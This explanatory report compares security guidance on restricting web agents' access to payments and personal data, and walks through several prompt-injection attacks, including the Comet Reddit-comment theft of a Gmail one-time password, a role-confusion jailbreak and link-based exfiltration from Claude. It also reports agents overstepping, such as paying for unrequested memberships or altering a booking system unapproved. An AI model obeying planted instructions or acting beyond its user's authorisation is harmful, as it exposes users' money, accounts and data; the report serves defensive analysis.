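# Limiting AI agents' access to payments and personal data: where security experts and frontier labs agree and differ

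## How web agents come to handle money and personal data

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a task for a user. It can buy a plane ticket to London, for example, while a chatbot can only answer questions about flights. Companies sell web agents as browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet), as assistants inside an existing browser (Gemini in Google's Chrome) and as browser extensions (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome). In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Perplexity (2026) said its agentic systems had millions of users.

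Much of what people do on the web involves a login, an address or a card number, so an agent needs access to them to be of much use there. Security agencies, independent researchers and frontier labs differ over how much access to allow and what an agent may do with it unsupervised.

### The signed-in browser

A web agent runs in a loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes software that turns the current page into text for the model, which returns an action such as "click" or "type". The software carries out that action in a browser, and the cycle repeats with the resulting page. The user states the task once, at the start, and everything the model reads after that comes from web pages.

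A web agent gets its access to a user's accounts from the browser it works in. When a person signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request to identify the user. The cookie does not show whether a person or a program made the request. An agent in a browser that is signed in to a mailbox, a shop and a bank can therefore act as the user at all three without having the passwords. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, a prompt in the product warned that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025).

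Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading or changing a page on another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank's page in another. An agent weakens this protection because it can read text on one site and type it into another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They carried out a complete cross-site data theft against Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack. They concluded that the separation between sites in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to malicious text. The products may have changed since, but the weakness follows from letting one program read and act on every site.

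Web agents differ in whether they start with the user's logins. *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes extensions that work in the user's live browser, agents that open a fresh browser on the same machine with no cookies or saved passwords, and agents that run in an isolated browser on a remote server. The last kind can still gain access to accounts if the user types in a password during the session and the service keeps it. Atlas offered a similar choice within one product. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* explains that in logged-out mode the agent uses no existing cookies and doesn't log in to any account without the user's specific approval.

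### Permission and autonomy

Permission is what an agent is technically able or allowed to read and do, such as opening a mailbox or submitting an order. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. People often run the two together, since a "powerful" agent tends to have plenty of both, but a designer can set each one separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has a great deal of autonomy and almost no reach. Another agent might hold many tools and stop to consult its user about how to use them. (They call the range of tools "agency"; it is close to what "permission" means here.)

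The same contrast for an agent that deals with flights:

| | Asks before each step | Acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow permission** (no signed-in accounts, no card) | Compares fares and checks with the user before opening each site | Checks fares every hour overnight and leaves a list |
| **Broad permission** (mailbox and saved card) | Prepares a booking and waits for approval at each step | Finds the dates, picks a flight and pays |

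The unsupervised agent in the top row can at worst waste a night on the wrong route. The supervised agent in the bottom row can do serious harm if its user approves a step without reading it. Making an agent pause for approval reduces its autonomy, but it can still use the login and the card unless its permission to use them is also removed.

The pause matters most before a consequential action, meaning one that can cause serious loss or is hard to undo, such as paying, sending, deleting or disclosing personal data. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes levels of autonomy, including one where the agent needs human approval for consequential actions and the next, where it can take them alone within set limits on its authority. Much of the disagreement about payments is over which of these two levels is safe enough.

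### Least privilege

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder described the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. In the strict form that matters for agents, the program gets only the access its current task needs, and only until the task ends. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name he can supply, but the airline may still bar him from printing the whole passenger list. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", so it is useful even when there is no attacker.

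General-purpose agents fit the rule badly because their tasks keep changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where programmers store code. One common type of access token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, across all the repositories open to the user. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but a token limited to those would fail if the next request were to repair some code. So users tend to hand over the broad token and leave it in place. A signed-in browser creates the same temptation with even coarser access, because a site's cookie usually allows everything the user can do there and is seldom limited to something like a single email.

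### How an outsider borrows the agent's powers

Agents with broad access can cause harm by two routes. Outsiders can manipulate the agent, or the agent can err or overstep with no attacker present. The notice that Perplexity answered, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), covers both: it lists attacks through adversarial data, and also the risk that an uncompromised model may nonetheless behave harmfully. (NIST adds models with deliberately planted backdoors, which are another form of outside manipulation, only earlier.)

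The outsider's main tool is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the model as the target instead of a person. The comparison fits the attacker's method but doesn't explain why it works so well on language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter considers the request an instruction and the CV data, but the model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers solved by passing commands and data separately, so that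 the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation to enforce. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to work, but vendors of browser agents still report some successful attacks after applying them, as Hossen notes.

The attacker gains the use of someone else's authority. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's classic account, describes a compiler (a program that translates code) on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler could write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep its own authority separate from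 the customer's. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its powers for someone else.

Hossen applies this analysis to the browser. The agent acts with the authority of the signed-in session on a target supplied by the page, and nothing checks that the two belong together. In one of his tests, a support engineer asks the agent to summarise a page about a billing export. A note on the page claims that the work is blocked until an access review is cleared, and suggests choosing the default option. The agent follows the link, presses "Approve access" for an outside program that the engineer never mentioned, and reports the problem as solved. The note is hard to filter partly because it reads like ordinary office text, with no demand to ignore the user.

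Hardy's solution was to replace the file name given to the compiler with a token that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. David C doubts that an equivalent solution exists inside a language model, and calls such models "inherently confusable". Hossen's remedy is consistent with that view. It has the website compare each request with what the user named in the task, and leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

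### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against the best-known combination, which gives one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can place instructions in the content that make the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

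All three were present in Comet in the summer of 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, describes an attack in which the user only asked for a summary of a Reddit page. Hidden instructions in a comment on the page led Comet's assistant to look up the user's email address on the Perplexity account page, trigger a login there, open the user's Gmail to read the one-time password, and post both the address and the password as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser, but the account of the attack is detailed and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

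Willison lists fourteen earlier cases in products from several companies, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the channel that sent data out. That fix is harder for a web agent, which is built to read strangers' pages and submit forms on them. Even loading an image from an address an attacker chose can send data out. Of the three ingredients, private data is the easiest for a user to withhold, and logged-out mode does roughly that.

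The trifecta covers data theft but not payments. An agent that reads a hostile page and holds a saved card can pay the wrong party without disclosing any private documents. The rule also doesn't cover acts such as the one in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI's own attack software planted an email in a test inbox. When a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. Parkinson and colleagues use a wider version of the rule that includes payments, because its third element is any channel that reaches outside or changes something.

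### Harm without an attacker

Agents also make mistakes on their own. OpenAI told customers at launch, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, that agent mode "may make mistakes on complex workflows". An agent might read 6/10 as 6 October when the sender meant 10 June. It might also overstep its instructions. If told to find the lowest price, it could enrol the user in a paid membership to get the members' discount. NIST calls this kind of behaviour "specification gaming", in which a system meets the stated goal but misses what the person wanted.

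A filter for malicious text doesn't help in either case, because there is no malicious text to find. Limiting the agent's spending or withholding a login works the same way whatever caused the mistake.

### One flight booking, step by step

Suppose a user attending a conference in Lisbon tells an agent in her signed-in browser to find the dates in the organiser's email, compare fares and book the cheapest suitable flight. Her instruction covers five steps, which differ in what they expose, and she can reverse only some of them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that saves a change to a version-controlled archive, and can restore the previous version, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant and cannot undo them.

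| Step | What the agent reads | What it can change | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dates | The organiser's email and, in a signed-in mailbox, potentially every other message | Nothing with read-only access; with full access it can send, forward and delete mail | She can often restore deleted mail; she cannot count on recalling a sent message |
| Compare fares | Airline and travel sites, with their adverts and reviews | Very little, perhaps a temporary hold on a seat | Yes, though the sites keep the route and dates she searched for |
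| Enter passport details | The booking form, and her passport data from wherever she keeps it | Who holds her name, date of birth and passport number | No |
| Enter card details | The payment form and her card number | Who is able to charge the card | In part: she can cancel the card, but the site may keep the number |
| Pay | The final price and the fare conditions | Her bank balance, and her contract with the airline | Sometimes, depending on the fare, the seller and the card issuer |

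The lethal trifecta is complete by the second step, before any card is involved, because the agent has access to her mailbox, reads pages that strangers wrote, and can submit forms. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes such a case, in which a malicious comment gets the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and take it to a hostile site. The mailbox also contains untrusted content, since anyone who knows her address can write to it.

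An error can start just as early. If the organiser changed the conference dates and the agent takes the old ones from an earlier email, it may carry out every later step correctly and still buy a ticket for the wrong week. She would see the mistake on the confirmation and might get some or all of the money back.

If the agent types her passport number into a fraudulent booking site, her bank may refund the fare, but it cannot recover the number. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that systems able to control information after its release were rare and incomplete, and a form on a stranger's website offers no such control. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a model also retains information it has read after its permission to read it ends. If she signs out of her mailbox after the first step, the agent can't open any more of her mail, but the messages it has already read stay in its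 working context, and it can still enter their contents into a form at any later step.

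## What published guidance recommends

Most published advice on AI agents is for organisations that build agents or run them on their own systems, and very little is for individuals using an agent for personal tasks such as booking a flight. Business and personal use have a lot in common, though, because companies also connect agents to mailboxes and payment systems. The main documents come from national cyber security agencies, from NIST and from OWASP, a global open-source community that publishes free security guidance. These documents have no legal force of their own.

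### The six-agency guidance

The most detailed of the official texts is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote and released it with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is intended for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

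Two recommendations near the start matter most for payments and personal data. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company could follow the first recommendation without following the second by giving an agent a credential that can only pay invoices from approved suppliers. The agent's access would be narrow, but it would be hard to call paying invoices a low-risk task. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying a repetitive process may be safer than automating it.

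The agencies illustrate the danger of broad access with a hypothetical company that uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The company is slow to notice because the changes and payments appear in the audit logs as a trusted agent's usual work. The agencies identify this as a confused deputy, the pattern Hardy described in his compiler example.

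Several of the agencies' recommendations apply to this case. If the agent could read contracts but not edit them, the attacker would gain less by taking it over. A person who had to approve each large payment might notice an unfamiliar payee. Logging is of limited help because the entries look normal, so the agencies also recommend monitoring that compares an agent's behaviour with an established baseline.

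The guidance gives considerable space to credentials, the keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. It recommends that organisations replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends, limit each to exact resources, operations and times, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. In one scenario, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up, and the system never checks that access again. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Credentials that expired after each support ticket would have given the attacker less time. But they wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a valid credential during the job, for example by paying a fraudulent invoice just after gaining permission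 to pay a real one.

People who use a browser agent can't easily follow this advice, because each website sets how long its login cookie lasts and what it allows. The nearest substitute is to sign out between tasks.

The agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions before the agent takes them. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the safeguard would depend on the same judgement it is meant to check. An attacker who can trick a model into paying a false invoice may also be able to trick it into classifying the payment as routine. Even without an attacker, a model that has misread its instructions may fail to recognise that an action needs approval.

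The agencies list system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress" (sending data out of the network) as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. They don't list payments, although many would qualify under their own test, which sorts actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Web agents send data out every time they submit a form, so an operator would have to decide which forms need a checkpoint. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before one of them acts when the stakes are moderate, and also requiring a human approver when the stakes are high.

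Other recommendations are meant to help an organisation find out what an agent did and undo it. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that the organisation can distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's and block that agent alone. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies give the example of an update agent with write access to a whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies also want organisations to be able to return a system to an earlier version known to work, although this doesn't recover a payment.

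It isn't clear how strictly the agencies mean the limit to low-risk tasks. Read literally, it rules out most agents that pay for things, and agents would seldom need the approval that the agencies prescribe for high-impact actions. Approval can serve as a backstop, and the agencies do want controls that stop an agent cleared for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. But they also recommend deploying agents in phases with increasing access and autonomy, and they conclude that organisations should begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that the limit is a starting point. CISA's (2026) announcement lists the warning against broad access among the main recommendations and doesn't mention the low-risk limit.

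Three of the agencies' scenarios involve money, but none of their recommendations do. They propose no spending cap and no amount above which a person must approve a payment. They note that agents attract attackers because they bring together users' prompts, company records and secret keys, and they recommend data-loss controls designed for how agents behave. In a closing disclaimer, the agencies say the material is general and not legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

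### Advice to individuals

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the low-risk limit to ordinary users, after news reports that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without its user's approval. It advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also advised them to review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly where it may deal with outside services or other people. A web agent deals with outside services at almost every step, so nearly everything it does would need this closer oversight.

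The notice doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". In the example of the flight to Lisbon, comparing fares in a signed-out browser would probably qualify. Searching a mailbox for the conference dates probably wouldn't, because the mailbox contains much other information, and entering a passport number or paying by card is even harder to call non-sensitive. A user who followed the advice would therefore use the agent for only one of the five steps and do the rest herself. The Directorate has promised more guidance for individuals, which may clarify which tasks qualify.

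Another Australian government body, the Digital Transformation Agency, took a more graded approach for the government's own departments. In June it added a section on agents to its technical standard for AI (DTA, 2026), based on the principle that different uses need different levels of control. The agency expects authorised staff to monitor agents in real time, adjust what they do and stop them if risks emerge. One use it has in mind is gathering the information staff need to approve applications for government services, which would often involve personal data.

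### Excessive agency

The six agencies refer readers to OWASP for lists of threats. The entry most directly relevant to access is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which is for developers. It defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause. The definition therefore covers the model's own mistakes as well as prompt injection.

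OWASP names three causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality means the operations built into the agent's tools, while permissions are what other systems allow the agent's account to do. An agent that only needs to read documents has excessive functionality if its tool includes a delete command, and excessive permissions if its account has the right to delete. Both count as permission in the sense used in section one.

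OWASP's main example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP gives a remedy for each cause:

- The developer can use a tool that has no sending function.
- The assistant can connect to the mailbox with a read-only token.
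- The user can review every draft and press "send" in person.

Any one of these measures would have blocked the forwarded email. The first two work even if the user pays no attention, but the third works only if the user reads the draft. None would be enough for a web agent, which can read a message with a read-only token and then type its contents into a form on another site.

OWASP also recommends that other systems check each request against a security policy, so that the model never decides whether an action is allowed. In one of its examples, an assistant uses a product database to recommend purchases. The assistant's account can read the product table but has no other access to the database, so no instruction, hostile or mistaken, can make the assistant change a record. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent the problem.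 A rate limit on payments, for instance, would slow a thief down and give the owner more time to notice.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models ranks excessive agency third, up from sixth in 2025, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information rank higher. OWASP (2026) attributes the new ranking partly to research on thousands of real incidents. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which failures occur than a poll of experts would be, but it doesn't show which remedies work. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said security should now proceed by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and by enforcing controls on what a system can access and do. The project has also been given an Agent Control Standard, meant to help organisations enforce such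 controls while an agent is running.

Google has adopted OWASP's term "excessive agency" in its advice to app developers. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends limiting the tools and phone permissions available to a model and requiring human approval for all high-impact operations. It lists financial loss among the harms.

### The ten risks for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for systems that plan and act. OWASP (2025) says it drew on more than 100 experts and intends the list for builders, defenders and decision-makers. The ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) include hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and agents that act against their purpose without outside prompting.

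*Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), includes an example about identity and privilege. A coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks during a handover to a second agent that should have had little authority. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and it makes a private code repository public. The work could have continued without either agent passing on the token. Sotiropoulos recommends tying tokens to a single workflow, checking authority continuously and requiring approval for each action.

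In his example of misplaced trust, an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that a payment to a supplier is safe, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. The company had a human approver, as the six agencies recommend, but the approver relied on the agent's account of the facts. So OWASP's specialists recommend human approval but also list it as something an attacker can exploit.

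Alongside least privilege, OWASP has a principle for autonomy called "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that under this principle an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A developer applying both principles to a payment agent would ask which accounts it needs to reach and whether it needs to act on them without approval.

### NIST's open questions

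NIST is working on standards for agents but has mostly published questions so far. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the request for information that Perplexity answered. The centre wants industry to lead the writing of technical standards and open protocols, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

NIST's most relevant text is a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards is OAuth, which lets a service give an app a limited token so that the app never needs the user's password. The paper calls for access systems to do three things that a browser cookie does not: distinguish an agent from a person, link the agent to whoever delegated the task,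 and record its actions under its own identity.

NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". The coding assistant connected to GitHub posed the same difficulty. Other guidance presents least privilege as a rule to follow, but NIST treats how to apply it as an open question. NIST also asks how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to tie a human approval to the agent that acted on it, and which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

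Little of this will help consumers soon, because the project covers agents inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing agents and those belonging to individuals to possible later rounds, and they exclude outside agents from untrusted sources for now. The Lisbon booking is out of scope on both counts, since the user is an individual and the airline knows nothing about the agent.

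The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST has released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and continues to invite more. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) If the project goes ahead, its main product will be a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

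### Autonomy for each type of action

Official texts tend to speak of "high-impact" actions without sorting them further. A cheat sheet for security leaders is more specific, and divides what an agent can do into five classes:

- **Read:** querying data such as logs and mailboxes.
- **Write:** making a change that the agent can undo by itself.
- **Send:** communicating with people outside the team.
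- **Spend:** committing money, credits or quota.
- **Delete:** removing something that is recoverable only from a backup, if at all.

The organisation then chooses a level of autonomy for each class. At the first level, a person does the work. At the second, the agent drafts and a person acts. At the third, the agent acts after approval. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits, and at the fifth, it acts alone and a person audits the results later. One agent can have different levels for different classes. For example, it might read a mailbox unsupervised but need approval to delete each message.

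This allows finer choices than a single setting for the whole agent. In the flight booking, the user could let the agent compare fares by itself but approve the passport form and the payment herself. Under the scheme, if an agent reads untrusted content, as any web agent does, the organisation should either require approval for costly or irreversible actions or tighten the limits on them, such as a cap in dollars. The scheme therefore allows an agent to pay small amounts without asking, which the Australian advice doesn't.

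The classes overlap. Paying on a website also sends it personal data, and an agent that only opens pages can still leak data. An organisation that gives an agent full autonomy for "read" actions still has to limit what the agent can read and which sites it can contact.

### Where the documents agree

The table compares the texts that make detailed recommendations, along with NIST's paper, which mostly asks questions.

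| | Least privilege | Human approval | Separate agent identity | Logging | Reversibility | Ceiling on task risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Yes | For high-impact actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| Australian Signals Directorate, for individuals, August 2026 | No broad access | Yes | No | No | No | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
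| OWASP on excessive agency, 2025 edition | Yes | For high-impact actions | No: acts with its user's authority | Yes, to limit damage | No | No |
| Sotiropoulos, January 2026 | Yes | For each action | In part: tokens tied to a workflow | Yes | No | No |
| Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | Open question | Open question | Main subject | Proposed | No | No |

Least privilege and human approval appear in every row of the table, though NIST is still asking how to achieve them. Logging and some form of agent identity are common in the texts for organisations. OWASP's 2025 entry differs on identity, recommending that an agent act with its particular user's authority so that it doesn't use a highly privileged shared account. Under NIST's proposal, an agent would have both its own identity and a recorded link to the person it acts for. Only the six-agency guidance recommends reversibility, although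 the cheat sheet also treats a recoverable action as a reason to allow more autonomy.

The recommendation to limit task risk appears in two documents, and the Australian Signals Directorate contributed to both. It is the only recommendation in the table that would keep an agent away from payments altogether. The others are all based on the assumption that an organisation may let an agent do something risky if the controls are good enough.

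The agreement on principles is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because they draw on one another. The six agencies tell organisations to use OWASP's lists when assessing threats, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a NIST specialist among the reviewers of the agentic Top 10. The six-agency guidance, OWASP's entry on excessive agency and the NIST paper also include no measurements of how well least privilege or human approval works against real attacks.

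Of these documents, the closest to a joint statement on payments by frontier labs and outside experts is a July 2026 international report on priorities for AI safety research. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and government officials. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, and others include traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. None of the principles is specific to payments or sets a ceiling on task risk. Each lab has addressed payments in its own product rules and advice to users.

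## The case for keeping agents away from payments and sensitive data

The strictest position is that a web agent should not have its user's logins, card details or private messages at all. In August 2025, after Brave published its attack on Comet, Willison wrote that he expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the advisory firm Gartner, the president of the messaging app Signal and a group of researchers at the AI company Hugging Face have each argued for some version of the same restraint. Their reasons differ in places, but the core of the case is an argument in four steps:

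1. A language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from text that somebody else wrote.
2. An attacker can keep trying until something works.
3. An agent in a signed-in browser can do whatever its user can do there.
4. Users and organisations should therefore withhold the access itself until models can tell instructions from data.

The case for restricting agents' access doesn't depend on attacks succeeding often. If an agent ignores the instructions on 999 hostile pages but follows those on the next one, its user can still lose the contents of a mailbox.

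### Telling instructions from data

The claim about language models has the strongest support of the four. David C attributes prompt injection to the lack of any boundary between instructions and data inside a model, and argued in December 2025 that developers may never fix it completely. In his view, training a model to favour its user's instructions, or labelling outside text as data, only makes an attack less likely to work. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

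Later research points the same way. Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that tell the model whether it came from the user or from the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which Willison discussed in June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models give more weight to the style of a passage than to its tag. In one example, a user asks how to make an illegal drug and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and claims that policy allows such requests from anyone wearing green. Models such as gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, can fall for this. When the researchers reworded the planted passages so that they sounded less like a model's reasoning, the average success of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen no difference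 in meaning. If models judge the source of a text by its style, an attacker only has to copy the right style. (The experiment doesn't tell us how often the strongest current models make this mistake.)

OpenAI's own chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem the day after the company launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser (reported in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Two months later, the company said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (reported in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

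The comparison with scams suggests a reply to the strict position. Employers give human assistants company cards even though fraudsters can deceive them too. If we accept that risk with people, a model's gullibility isn't enough by itself to rule out access.

The Decoder objected to comparing prompt injection with phishing. It argued that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a flaw in the architecture of language models, which OpenAI has to fix. Treating them as alike, it said, shifts responsibility onto users. That is a reasonable point about who should fix the flaw, but it doesn't show that an agent is easier to fool than a person.

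Willison had a different answer, based on accountability. Stuckey had written that OpenAI wanted people to trust its agent as they would a competent and security-aware friend. Willison replied that he would let a trusted friend use his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system faces none. Fear of those consequences works well against snooping or carelessness, but less well against deception, which is closer to prompt injection, because an honest friend who believes a fake email isn't weighing the consequences.

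A better reason to treat agents differently from human assistants is that many people use the same agent. A trick that fools one human assistant may fail on the next, but a web page that fools a popular agent may do so for thousands of users. Willison points out that centralisation also helps defenders, because OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. The users attacked first would still lose their data or money.

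### How many tries an attacker gets

Willison often says that 99% is a failing grade in application security. Safeguards that work most of the time are useful against accidents, but an attacker will adapt and look for the cases they miss.

In July 2026, Willison described an attack, found by Ayush Paul, that extracted personal data from the Claude chatbot. Claude remembers details from a user's past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic knew that a hostile page might tell Claude to open an address containing the user's secrets, which would send them to the address's owner. So it allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site that claimed to need the user's name before it would let an AI assistant in, and offered one link for each letter of the alphabet.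 Claude spelled out the name by following the links, and Paul's server recorded each one. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

Anthropic has since closed the gap by stopping Claude from following such links. The case supports the strict position in two ways. An outsider got around the safeguard even though it was a fixed rule that didn't depend on the model's judgement. The loss was also limited to what Claude held, and if Claude had had access to a mailbox, the same trick might have revealed something more sensitive than an employer's name.

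There is also good evidence on the other side. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his test assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. The result surprised Willison, who accepted that the labs' training had made such attacks much harder. Vendors have since reported that attacks on newer models very rarely succeed. Willison still advised against any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

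Attackers can't keep trying without limit, though, because their attempts leave traces. Google suspended an account during Irarrázaval's challenge for receiving too many emails. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But much of that refining can happen out of sight. OpenAI's own attack software tries an attack in simulation, observes how the agent would respond, and tries again with a better version. It has found strategies that the company's human testers missed. An outsider knows less about the model but can practise in much the same way on a personal copy of the product.

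The strict position is harder to defend because its supporters can't point to a large theft. Willison predicted that coding agents would have a disaster in 2026 with an effect on the industry on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle accident, and in August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong. There have been smaller cases, though. In June he described how hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to them. The hackers didn't need to hide any instructions, because Meta had let the assistant change account details and it did what they asked.

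Security researcher Johann Rehberger warns that organisations tend to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and become a little less careful each time nothing goes wrong. He is right that this absence proves little. It is some evidence that the risk to an ordinary user has been modest so far, but a poor guide to the risk once agents have access to more accounts and become more profitable to attack.

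### How much a signed-in agent holds

Some products give an agent less access than its user has. According to OpenAI's help page at launch, the agent in Atlas could not read saved passwords, use autofill data or download files. A user can also limit the agent's access by signing in to only one site.

Keeping an agent away from payments and sensitive accounts offers much less protection if it can read the user's email. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava names email, passwords and payment details as the things to guard most carefully. He says email is particularly dangerous because so many other services send password resets there. An agent with access only to the mailbox could use it to get into a shop or bank account. Bhargava also says he would never let an agent wire money. He co-founded Descope, an identity security company,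 so he has a commercial interest in his preferred solution, which is to give agents their own identities and limited permissions. But his point about password resets doesn't depend on that interest, and the attack on Comet used a one-time password from Gmail in this way.

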